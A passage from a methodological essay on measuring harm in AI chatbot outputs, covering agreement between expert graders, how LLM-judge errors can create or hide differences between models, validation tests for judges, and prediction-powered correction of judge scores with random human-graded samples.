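Alpha is the only measure that both teams report, and the gap between their values is too wide for chance or the choice of formula to explain. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha using a version that accounts for the size of each disagreement, and again without the ratings that the grading form fills in automatically. They got values between 0.76 and 0.81.

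The rubrics probably account for part of the disagreement between graders. Jafari and colleagues found the lowest agreement on the factor for boundaries and disclaimers, where alpha was −0.20. A negative alpha indicates systematic disagreement. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A rated 4. In interviews, Expert C said a response deserved a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.

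Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no better rubric could settle. The conflict is real, but the rubric also left graders to resolve it themselves. Level 2 was for a response with no disclaimer that "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A polite response with no disclaimer and no overstepping fits neither, so each psychiatrist had to decide where it belonged. In VERA-MH, a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI counts as suboptimal with low potential for harm, and a clinician who thinks the failure is dangerous can still apply that rule. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the agreement between clinicians and LLM judges to narrower questions and a fixed order of steps.

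Some of the low agreement may be because most responses were safe. On the psychiatrists' severity scale, 5 meant no foreseeable harm, and their average scores were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73. When most responses are near the safe end, they differ little in severity, which can lower the ICC. The researchers read the scale backwards in their discussion, taking Expert C's 4.73 as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most danger and was therefore strict throughout. By the rubric, Expert C saw the least danger. This weakens the claim that each expert followed one coherent philosophy, though it does not affect the agreement figures.

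The contrast shows that poor agreement is not inevitable when clinicians grade chatbots, even on suicide risk, which was among the hardest subjects for the psychiatrists. It does not show which difference between the studies mattered. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study all worked for Spring Health, which developed the evaluation. Bentley and colleagues, who all work for the company and hold shares in it, acknowledge that a common culture may have raised the clinicians' agreement. The clinicians also received regular feedback, judged longer conversations, and graded only one subject. Separating these causes would take a trial in which both panels grade the same outputs with both rubrics. Both teams have published their ratings, so outsiders can at least check the calculations.

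Some of the disagreements behind the higher figure were also sharp. When two clinicians disagreed in the VERA-MH study, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two extremes of the scale. These splits made up 27.5% of disagreements, or nearly 5% of all pairs of ratings. They occur because the most severe item in the rubric decides the category, so two clinicians who differ only on whether a chatbot gave a proper crisis number can end up at opposite extremes.

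### What to do when agreement is low

When agreement is low, the team should examine the cases where graders disagreed. Sometimes one grader scores differently from the rest, and sometimes all the disagreements involve one kind of output or one line of the rubric. The right response depends on the cause.

If graders disagree because someone missed a sentence or misread a step, the registered adjudication procedure will resolve the disagreement. For example, a specialist who looks again can often tell whether a protocol for growing a virus would fail at its fourth step, because that is a question of fact. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that longer discussion might have produced conformity, that one expert would have had to abandon a professional philosophy, and that there was no correct answer to find. As one expert said, "There's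 no blood test for a good response." Their argument is strong for boundaries and empathy but much weaker for factual questions, such as whether the chatbot gave a working crisis number.

If graders hold different views of what harm is, the team should report the spread of their results. In the invented trial, suppose three experts find 150, 200 and 260 harmful outputs in A, and 152, 203 and 255 in B. They differ greatly in strictness, but all three find almost no gap between A and B, so the trial's conclusion does not depend on which of them the team hired. Now suppose the strictest expert finds 260 in A and 320 in B. The conclusion then depends on whose definition of harm the reader accepts, and a majority vote would hide this. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their outlook before they start, so that readers can see which outlook produced which ratings, and a grading plan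 can easily include this step.

If the rubric is ambiguous, the team should revise it, register the new version, and grade fresh outputs with it. The team should not reuse the old outputs, because the graders have already discussed them and the new wording was made to fit them. High agreement on them would show only that the team had resolved those cases. To avoid a second full round of grading, the team should look for ambiguities in the practice round, and again in a blind check after the first 100 or 200 trial outputs.

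Teams should also limit revisions to the rubric and report every round. Otherwise they may keep rewriting it until agreement is high enough to pass, and the easiest way to raise agreement is to ask simpler questions. Graders will agree almost perfectly on whether an answer contains a warning, but that is a poor measure of whether the answer is dangerous.

Disagreement can also differ between models. The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries lay 0.92 points from their mean for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4, the next highest. A trial's analysts should therefore calculate agreement separately for each arm once they are unblinded. If the experts dispute many more of B's outputs than A's, a rule that counts disputed outputs as harmful will by itself create a gap in measured harm between the two models.

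### Would more graders help?

Averaging works well on random mistakes, which a majority vote among three graders mostly cancels out.

Jafari and colleagues' own figures partly contradict their claim that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve the kind of systematic disagreement they found. The ICC was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of all three. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* graders as *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one. By that formula, nine psychiatrists would reach 0.75, which many researchers consider good. For the boundaries factor, where *r* was 0.087, reaching 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists.

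The formula assumes that the extra graders come from the same pool as the first ones. If they do, a second panel of 32 would give much the same averages as the first, but those averages would mix two standards. Expert A's average for boundaries was 3.82 and Expert C's was 2.13. If half the profession shares each view, a very large panel will settle near 3, which represents neither. Averaging would also not answer the developer's main question of whether chatbots have to remind users that they are machines, so somebody has to decide that and write it into the rubric.

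Differences in strictness between graders matter less when comparing two arms, as long as each grader reads the same share of both. Suppose each output in the invented trial has only one reader, and a strict grader flags 30% of what she reads while a lenient one flags 10%. If each reads half of A and half of B, both arms come out at 20%. If the strict grader happens to read 600 outputs from B and 400 from A, and the lenient one reads the rest, the team will count 180 harmful outputs in A and 220 in B. That difference is statistically significant but due entirely to the allocation. The person who holds the key to the arms can prevent it by splitting each arm evenly between the graders.

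Adding graders does not correct mistakes that all of them make. If all the graders trained in the same department and consider a certain technique obsolete, a panel of 30 will overlook it just as a panel of three would.

### Agreement is not correctness

Two graders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If the experts in the invented trial all believed that a safety warning makes dangerous instructions harmless, they would pass every answer that opens with a warning and then explains how to make a toxin, and kappa could still be 1.00. James describes this as the difference between reliability and validity, and notes that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement. He also warns that similar experts may agree because they share a bias, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement when graders fall back on quick judgements.

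Evidence that graders are correct has to come from something other than their agreement. For a laboratory protocol, someone could safely try part of it. For free text, the evidence can come from the pre-classified outputs mixed into the trial. For questions such as the right tone for a suicidal user, the answer may only become clear months later from what happens to people, and the psychiatrists said they could not see this from a single response. Low agreement doesn't prove that the graders did poor work either, since an output may be ambiguous.

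Disagreement among experts also limits how well anyone can show that an LLM judge matches them. If a judge were right about every output in the invented trial, and one expert flagged 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, the two would agree on 94% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.82. All of the disagreement would come from the expert's errors, but nobody could tell from those figures alone whether the judge was perfect or flawed. A majority of several experts is a better standard because it contains fewer errors.

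The problem gets worse when experts disagree systematically. A judge that matched Expert A on all 170 responses that A rated 4 for boundaries could match Expert C on at most seven of them. Its accuracy would depend almost entirely on which psychiatrist the team had chosen as the standard.

For this reason, some researchers compare the judge with the experts in the same way they compare the experts with one another. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares the agreement between a model and the experts with the agreement between pairs of experts. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the model to the pool of human raters and recalculates alpha. Bentley and colleagues did this too, and alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.76, which suggests that GPT-4o behaved much like another clinician.

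They also measured the judge against the clinicians' consensus, and alpha was 0.81. This is higher than the 0.77 between single clinicians, but it doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because the consensus averages out some of the clinicians' individual mistakes. James reports that, for the same reason, human agreement is not a hard limit on how well a model can score.

An overall figure can also hide the errors that matter most. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges caught between 77% and 85% of the consensus ratings of high potential for harm. At those rates, a judge would miss 30 to 45 of the 200 harmful outputs in each arm of the invented trial. The clinicians would miss some too, but the study does not report how many. Finding out would mean comparing each clinician with the others, as with Dev and colleagues' biologists.

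## What do machine scores show before any human grade is in?

A trial whose registered primary endpoint is the human grade has no primary result until human grades are in. In the invented trial, the judge's first-day scores support only a narrower statement, such as "our judge, with this prompt, flagged 22% of A's outputs and 30% of B's". Concluding that B is more harmful than A requires assuming that the judge's errors did not produce the gap.

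Researchers can publish useful results before human grading if they limit their claims to what the machine scores show. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students, using five LLM judges and seven measures. Their procedure ends with grading by dental experts, which they describe as "proposed but not performed". One model came out ahead in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure. They call this only a lean, because no measure separated the models under their decision rule and because some of the other model's responses broke off early.

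### How scoring errors change the count

The share of outputs that a judge flags depends on the share that is truly harmful, *p*, and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

flagged rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the harmful outputs that the judge catches, and the second counts the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. In arm A, 200 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the judge catches 180 of them. With a specificity of 0.95, it also flags 40 of the 800 harmless outputs. It flags 220 outputs in total, or 22%, slightly above the true 20%.

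If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both arms, subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives a simple result:

gap in flagged rates = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.85. If B were 30% harmful, the judge would flag 30.5% of it, and the true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5. If the true gap is zero, the expected gap in flags is also zero, however bad the judge. Equal errors therefore shrink a real difference but don't create one, except by chance. They also keep its direction if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. A judge that flags 30% of harmful outputs and 30% of harmless ones has a sum of 1, and its flags give no information about harm. If the sum is below 1, the judge flags harmless outputs at a higher rate than harmful ones, and the direction reverses.

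One judge in the Coin Flip study was right 54% of the time. On a set that is half harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a judge with that accuracy has a multiplier (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.08. It would shrink a true 10-point gap between models to 0.8 points. A finding of "no difference" from such a judge therefore gives almost no information about how the models compare.

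Even a good judge can miss a real difference when harm is rare. Suppose that 2% of A's outputs are harmful and 4% of B's. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 6.7% of A's outputs and 8.4% of B's, an increase of only a quarter when the true rate doubles. With 1,000 outputs in each arm, the difference in true rates would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.009), but the difference in flagged rates would not (p ≈ 0.15).

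All of this depends on the errors being equal. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, make the same assumption for medicine and say it would typically hold when assessors are blinded. The assumption needs closer examination when the judge is an LLM.

### A gap of 8 points that is not there

Suppose B tends to restate a dangerous request before refusing it, and the judge wrongly flags some of these refusals because of the alarming words. The judge's sensitivity is still 0.90, but its specificity on B's outputs falls to 0.85.

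| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful outputs the judge flags | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless outputs | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless outputs the judge flags | 40 | 120 |
| All flags | 220 (22%) | 300 (30%) |

The gap is 8 points with a standard error of about 2, so it lies about four standard errors from zero (z ≈ 4.1). If the arms were equally harmful and the judge treated them alike, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 20,000 trials. The arithmetic is right, but B is not more harmful. The significance test accounts only for random variation in the models' outputs, and not for the judge's reaction to B's habit of restating requests, which recurs in every trial.

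The mistake can't be detected from the 2,000 scores alone. If B's true harmful rate were 29.4%, a judge with the same error rates in both arms would on average produce the same 220 and 300 flags.

If a team that doubts the result generates more outputs, the false gap will look more certain, because it stays at 8 points while the interval around it narrows.

| Outputs per arm | Typical 95% interval for the gap | Chance that the false gap is significant |
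|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 to 20 points | 25% |
| 1,000 | 4 to 12 points | 98% |
| 10,000 | 7 to 9 points | almost 100% |

Scoring each output five times and keeping the median has the same limitation. It reduces variation between runs but not the errors the judge makes on every run.

The rarer the harm, the more a comparison between arms depends on the judge's false alarms rather than its misses. When 20% of the outputs are harmful, a difference in specificity between the arms affects the other 80%, so each point of specificity has four times the effect of a point of sensitivity. A fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 creates a significant gap of 4 points, while sensitivity would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.72 to do the same.

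Differential error can also hide a real difference, which is worse for a safety team. Suppose experts would find 20% of A's outputs harmful and 25% of B's, but the harmful advice in B's outputs is worded more subtly, so the judge catches only 72% of it, compared with 90% for A. With specificity at 0.95 in both arms, the judge would flag 22.0% of A's outputs and 21.75% of B's. The new version would produce harmful outputs a quarter more often than the old one, but the judge would flag both at nearly the same rate.

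### Do judges really err more in one arm?

There is some evidence on this question, most of it from small samples. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing to an employer, and inventing funny phrases from sets of letters. A landing page had described the model accurately to some of them and oversold or undersold it to others. GPT-5 then scored the results, and three blinded human raters graded 54 submissions for each task.

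| Task | Correlation between two human raters | Correlation between the judge and the average of three raters | What a fourth human rater should reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Message to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The researchers compare the overall figures in the middle two columns, 0.298 and 0.301, and conclude that the judge agreed with the raters about as closely as they agreed with one another. This comparison makes the judge look better than it is, because an average of three people is easier to match than one person, as with the clinicians' consensus on suicide risk. The last column corrects for this. If *r* is the correlation between two raters, another rater of the same quality should correlate with the average of three at roughly *r* × √(3 ÷ (1 + 2*r*)). By that standard, the judge was better than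 a person at the image task, which had a target to compare against, and less than half as good as a person at the two open-ended tasks. Applying a harm rubric to free text is probably closer to the open-ended tasks.

Weak agreement alone would only shrink differences. It is more worrying that the judge scored GPT work more generously than Claude work, especially since the judge is itself a GPT model. The 0.18-point difference just misses significance (p = 0.07), so it could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a bias of that size. The judge's scores also correlated less with the human raters' scores on GPT work (0.18) than on Claude work (0.48).

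This possible bias does little damage to the study's own conclusions. The study mainly compares people who had read different descriptions of their model, and equal numbers in each group used GPT and Claude, so any bias towards GPT would raise every group's scores alike. It would, however, distort a comparison of GPT with Claude based on the same scores. Whether a judge's error is differential depends on which arms the researchers are comparing, so a judge that works well in one trial can give misleading results in another.

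The study also used a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify people's messages to the chatbot as collaborative or directive. Its agreement with human annotators was only fair (kappa 0.27, against 0.51 among the annotators). The classifier did not know which description a person had read, but its error rates could still have differed between groups. On the phrase-writing task, people whose model had been oversold wrote shorter messages, which may be harder to classify. Blinding is therefore not enough to support the researchers' claim that the errors fell equally on every group and could only weaken the differences between them.

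Some differential error comes from the software that prepares the text rather than from the judge's reading of it. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 situation reports that professionals wrote after disasters with 261 that language models wrote from social media posts. LLM judges marked each of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties or shelter, as absent, partial or present. To limit input length, Kumar's software cut off reports after 20,000 characters. Of the 100 professional reports on the three main disasters, 56 were longer than that. When he had 12 of these judged again in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Cyclone Idai, a judge built on Google's Gemini had scored the best group of machine reports 0.006 higher than the professional ones. Of the 56 professional reports on Idai, 30 were over the limit. If all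 30 had gained 0.056, the professional average would have risen by about 0.03, five times the machine reports' lead.

Missing scores can be just as lopsided. Another of Kumar's judges, from the Qwen family, returned no usable verdict on one kind of information for 28 of the 56 professional reports on Idai, but for only 3 of the 102 machine reports. These faults are easy to find without human grading. In the invented trial, the colleague who holds the key to the arms could count the missing scores and cut-off outputs in A and B on the first day, and someone could fix the software before anyone interprets a gap between their scores.

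### Can an earlier validation be carried over?

A team in this position will often point to an earlier test in which its judge agreed well with people. Kumar's study helps check that argument because he tested four judges against a threshold he had set beforehand. He wrote his project plan before grading anything but did not post it on a public registry. Under the plan, a judge passed if its agreement with a person reached 0.7 on 100 items. The plan did not name the statistic. His scoring code used raw agreement, but some of his notes referred to kappa, so he reports both.

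| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Luna (OpenAI) | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Qwen | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemini | 0.91 | 0.80 |

All four judges pass on raw agreement, but only Gemini passes on kappa. Under the plan's wording, a less candid researcher could have reported all four as validated.

The results for different kinds of text cast more doubt on the idea that a validation carries over from one setting to another. Luna's kappa was 0.76 on items from professional reports and 0.47 on items from machine-written ones, so someone who had tested it only on professional reports would have overestimated how well it agreed with people on machine-written ones. Gemini's kappa also fell, from 0.86 to 0.73. Kumar compared professional reports with machine-written ones, so the lower agreement affects only one side of the comparison. The two judges also disagreed about the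 outcome on Idai. Luna scored the professionals higher, 0.845 to 0.819, while Gemini scored the best machine reports very slightly higher. Kappa cannot show which judge was closer to the truth, because it measures how often a judge and a person differ but not in which direction.

The evidence is thin in places, since each of those kappas rests on about 50 items, all from one disaster, and Kumar was the only human grader and also approved the 15 categories. Part of the fall may also come from the mix of labels, because kappa drops when one label becomes more common. Even so, if a judge's agreement with a human grader falls this much between two kinds of report on the same cyclone, it could easily fall as much between two versions of a model.

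In a trial of a new model, at least one arm consists of outputs that were not available for any earlier validation. If the team in the invented trial had checked its judge on A's outputs last year, it would have found a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Both figures would have been correct for A, but the team could not have learned from them that the judge would have problems with B's outputs.

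### The alternative annotator test

The best-known formal procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human graders is the *alternative annotator test*, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 outputs, and works as follows for yes/no grades:

1. The people and the judge grade the same outputs separately.
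2. The analyst sets one person aside and, for each output, checks whether the judge or that person matches more of the remaining people. If they match equally, both get credit.
3. The analyst tests whether the judge's share of credits is at least as high as the person's, less a margin that allows for the lower cost of the machine. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
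4. The analyst repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This is better than comparing a judge's accuracy with a threshold somebody picked, because it measures the judge against a real grader on the same material. But it would not catch the problem in the invented trial. Suppose three experts each flag 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, with independent mistakes, and that they and the judge grade 100 of B's outputs. On average, the judge matches the other two experts better than the third expert does on about 5 outputs, worse on about 12, and equally well on 83. The judge's share of credits is 0.88 and the expert's is 0.95. That difference of 0.07 is well inside the margin of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.001), so the judge wins. The same holds for the other two experts, and on A's outputs the judge is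 as good as any of them. The judge would pass the test in both arms and still report a false gap of 8 points.

Replacing one human grader and comparing two arms place different demands on a machine judge. A judge can be a tolerable substitute for one expert on any single output and still be slightly harsher on arm B's outputs than on arm A's. Over 1,000 outputs, that slight harshness can show up as a difference between the arms.

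With a margin of 0.1, the judge would have failed on B. The suggested margins are therefore an odd fit for safety work. They make the test easiest to pass on tasks that call for experts, because experts are expensive, but mistakes on those tasks are serious too. Calderon and colleagues do say that the margin may depend on how serious errors are and that high-stakes uses can require a higher winning rate. A safety team should use both options when it writes its plan.

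They advise testing a judge separately in each domain where it will be used, and a trial should likewise test its judge separately on each arm. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, did something close to this with answers to German law exam questions. Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, won against 60% of the blind reviewers on answers by people, including people who had used AI tools, and against none on answers by language models. All six judges they tried did worse on the machine-written answers. Yet the six largely agreed with one another, and the other five ranked the 12 competing AI systems almost as the main judge did (correlations of 0.92 to 0.97). A team that relied on this agreement instead of human grades would have missed the judges' worse performance on machine-written answers.

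The small sample limits what the failure shows. Each reviewer had graded 7 to 21 of the relevant answers, far fewer than the recommended minimum, and the 60% passing rate has a 95% interval of 15% to 95%. With so few answers, a judge can fail because the test lacks the statistical power to pass it. The judge's correlation with the reviewers' average also fell from 0.76 to 0.64, which is weak evidence of a real decline.

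*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the requirement that the same people grade every output, which suits large projects where each expert reads only a few. It draws three human grades for each output, replaces one with the machine's, and checks that the panel's agreement does not fall by more than a set margin. By default, disagreement may grow by up to 10%. If three experts have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, and the panel with the machine in it has to stay reliably above 0.67. Across 20 datasets, machine judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when each judge used its best prompt out of five, but that prompt was picked after seeing the results, so a team should expect a lower rate with a new prompt.

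Both tests need human grades. A team can run them before the trial on older outputs, with the limits that Kumar's figures illustrate, but on the first day of open grading neither test provides any information about a new model's outputs.

### When provisional scores hold up

Medicine has long used provisional scores that a slower, more authoritative process later replaces. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes how, in many stroke trials, doctors at each hospital assess the outcome first and then send the scans, notes or recordings to a central panel, whose verdict normally goes into the analysis. When researchers have compared the two, the hospital doctors' assessments have usually been close to the panel's.

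*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* examined a trial in which 4,881 patients took aspirin with either clopidogrel or a placebo after a minor or transient stroke. Central review did not substantially change the estimated effects. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* found the same for serious adverse events in another stroke trial.

Close agreement on individual patients was not necessary for this. In a trial across nine European countries, local and central assessors gave different disability scores in 25.8% of cases, according to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*. The estimated effects of three treatments still came out similarly neutral:

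| Treatment | Odds ratio, local scores (95% interval) | Odds ratio, central scores (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | 0.83 (0.58–1.18) | 0.91 (0.64–1.29) |
| Paracetamol | 1.19 (0.88–1.61) | 1.15 (0.85–1.55) |
| Metoclopramide | 0.73 (0.54–1.00) | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |

The error formula predicts this result when mistakes fall equally on both arms. Disagreement on a quarter of the patients blurs the comparison but doesn't favor either arm. The last row, though, shows the risk of announcing results early. On local scores, metoclopramide's interval just touched 1, which a team could have described as a borderline effect. On central scores, little sign of an effect remained.

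The heart-failure evidence is more mixed. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* looked at seven trials of more than 1,000 patients each. Central panels confirmed 88% to 99% of the cardiovascular deaths reported by local doctors, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure. Treatment effects from the two sources tracked each other well for deaths (R² = 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less well for admissions (0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.83). The provisional result was therefore less dependable for admissions, which left more room for interpretation. However, the panels were not clearly more accurate. Patients whose admissions they rejected later died at about the same rate as those whose admissions they confirmed, so the local doctors may have been picking up real illness that the panels' definition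 excluded.

Provisional scores were biased when assessors knew who was receiving the drug. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* compared the assessments of local doctors, who had this knowledge, with those of central reviewers. The doctors slightly overestimated how well the drugs delayed the growth of the cancer, but not how often tumours shrank. Only about half of the reports that said they used both kinds of assessment gave both results, so the published comparisons may not be typical. The PLATO trial of two anti-clotting drugs is also the subject of an unresolved dispute. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary data suggesting an imbalance between hospital and central diagnoses.

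Medical trials give a team some reason to expect that its judge's verdict will hold up under human grading, but the comparison favors the judge. A doctor who does not know which treatment a patient received usually cannot react to it, while an LLM judge reads the text in which the two models differ. In that respect, the judge is more like the cancer doctors than the blinded assessors in the stroke trial of clopidogrel. The provisional scorers in these trials were also trained people who used the same definitions as the panel.

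Nagl and colleagues report one case in which human grading supported an AI judge's result. The judge scored people who could use AI tools 15.7 points higher out of 100 on the law questions than people who could not. Blind human reviewers, who graded a subset, found a gap of about 14 points. An error of two points is small relative to that effect, and the judge's scores were on average almost exactly the same as the reviewers'.

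The size of the gap is therefore the most useful thing to look at before any human grade is in. In the invented trial, a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.85 is enough to explain the whole 8 points, and a judge could plausibly lose that much on a new writing style. If the judge had instead flagged 22% of A and 52% of B, its specificity on B would have had to fall below 0.58 to produce the gap with no real difference between A and B. That is much harder to believe of a judge that had done well on A, though the Coin Flip study shows it is possible.

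## What can be concluded when only some outputs are graded?

A few weeks into the invented trial, the experts have graded some of the 2,000 outputs, and the team has the judge's scores for all of them. How much the team can conclude depends on how the graded outputs were chosen. If the team drew them at random, 100 grades from each arm are enough to correct the judge's scores and put a margin of error on the result. If the experts chose for themselves which outputs to grade first, even 500 grades might establish very little.

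### The range with no assumptions

Suppose the experts have graded 100 of an arm's 1,000 outputs and found 20 harmful, and nobody knows why those 100 were graded first. The other 900 could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the arm's true rate of harmful outputs could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. The judge's scores cannot narrow that range unless the team assumes something about the judge's errors on the ungraded outputs.

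The range narrows only as fast as the number of ungraded outputs falls. The table assumes that a fifth of the graded outputs in each arm are harmful.

| Graded per arm | Possible harmful rate in each arm | Possible gap between the arms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% to 92% | −90 to +90 points |
| 500 | 10% to 60% | −50 to +50 points |
| 900 | 18% to 28% | −10 to +10 points |
| 980 | 19.6% to 21.6% | −2 to +2 points |

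These bounds are of little use early in grading but valuable at the end. If graders refuse to read the last 20 outputs in each arm, the team can report that the missing grades could move the gap by at most two points, whatever the reason for the refusal.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

A random sample allows a much stronger conclusion, because the judge's errors on the sampled outputs are then a fair guide to its errors on the rest. The calculation takes the judge's rate over all the outputs and adds the average difference between human and machine on the graded ones:

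corrected rate = machine mean over all outputs + mean of (human − machine) over the graded outputs

Each score is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In arm B, the judge flagged 30% of the 1,000 outputs as harmful. In a random sample of 100 outputs from the arm, people and the judge both flagged 18, the judge alone flagged 12, and people alone flagged 2. The human score minus the judge's score averages (2 − 12) ÷ 100, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 20%.

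The variance of this estimate, which determines its margin of error, is

Var(Y)/N + (1/n − 1/N) × Var(Y − f)

where *Y* is the human grade, *f* is the machine score, *N* is the number of outputs in the arm and *n* is the number graded. The first term would remain even if people graded everything, because the model would write different outputs on another day. The second is the price of grading only some of them. In arm B, Var(Y) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and Var(Y − f) is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The total is 0.00016 + 0.009 × 0.13 = 0.00133. Its square root is 0.0365, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin of 7.1 points.

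| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by people and judge | 18 | 18 |
| Flagged by the judge alone | 4 | 12 |
| Flagged by people alone | 2 | 2 |
| Flagged by neither | 76 | 68 |
| Judge's rate over all 1,000 | 22% | 30% |
| Correction | −2 points | −10 points |
| Corrected rate | 20% ± 5.2 | 20% ± 7.1 |
| Rate from the 100 human grades alone | 20% ± 7.8 | 20% ± 7.8 |

The corrected gap between the arms is 0 ± 8.8 points, compared with ± 11.1 from the human grades alone. Adding the judge's scores narrows the margin as much as about 58 extra human grades in each arm would. But 100 grades per arm cannot rule out the 8-point gap in the judge's scores, which is still inside the interval. With 400 per arm, the margin falls to about 4.8 points and the team can reject that gap. If three readers each spend eight minutes on every output, grading 100 outputs per arm takes 80 hours and grading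 400 takes 320, compared with 800 hours for grading all the outputs.

The same formula gives the number of grades needed for a registered equivalence margin. For the interval to fit within ±5 points, the team needs at least 365 grades per arm with the judge's help, or about 490 without it. With 1,000 outputs, the team cannot meet a two-point margin even if people grade them all. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives general formulas for planning sample sizes, and warns that researchers who treat machine scores as human grades will plan samples that are too small.

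### An old survey method

Machine-learning researchers call this correction *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), proposing the method for scientists who have a few expensive measurements and many machine-learning predictions, such as those in astronomy or protein research. Their framework also covers medians and regression coefficients. They acknowledge that, for a simple average, it is the *difference estimator* that survey statisticians already used.

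*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same formula as the difference estimator, which it traces to 1976 work by Cassel and colleagues. For example, a survey office might have an old tax register listing every household's income and interview a few hundred randomly chosen households to learn how far off the register is. In AI evaluation, the judge's scores take the place of the register, and human grades take the place of the interviews. In both cases, the random draw makes the estimate valid however inaccurate the register or scores are, and inaccuracy only widens the margin of error.

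The variance formulas in these papers differ slightly. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the graded and ungraded outputs as two separate samples, which gives arm B a margin of 7.7 points instead of 7.1. Mozer treats the graded outputs as part of the whole, as here, but prints Var(f) where the exact first term is Var(Y), which gives 7.3. Mozer also points out that a team may care only about the outputs in hand, in which case the first term disappears and B's margin is 6.7 points.

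Since 2025, several papers have adapted these methods to LLM judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the correction to search rankings, where people grade single documents but the score applies to the whole list. Other papers examine when the correction helps and whether one correction can be used for two models.

### When the judge's scores help

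The plain correction is an improvement only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). In arm B, these are 0.13 and 0.16, so the gain is small. If the judge had wrongly flagged 16 of the 100 sampled outputs instead of 12, Var(Y − f) would be 0.160 and the judge would not help. With more false alarms, the team would do better to ignore the judge. In a real example from *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), people graded 10% of the outputs on two tasks. Adding a raw judge had the same effect as collecting 2% more human grades on one task and 40% fewer on the other.

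One remedy is to give the machine scores less weight. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies them by a factor, λ, chosen to minimize the variance. A λ of 1 is the plain correction, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. Suppose chance puts 35 flagged outputs in the sample from arm B instead of the expected 30, and people find 21 of those and 2 of the other 65 harmful. The human grades alone give 23%. The plain correction overshoots, giving 30 + (23 − 35) = 18%. With the best λ for this judge, about 0.57, the estimate is 23 + 0.57 × (30 − 35), or 20.1%. Tuning reduces the margin for B from 7.1 points to 6.1, and the margin for the gap from 8.8 to 7.9.

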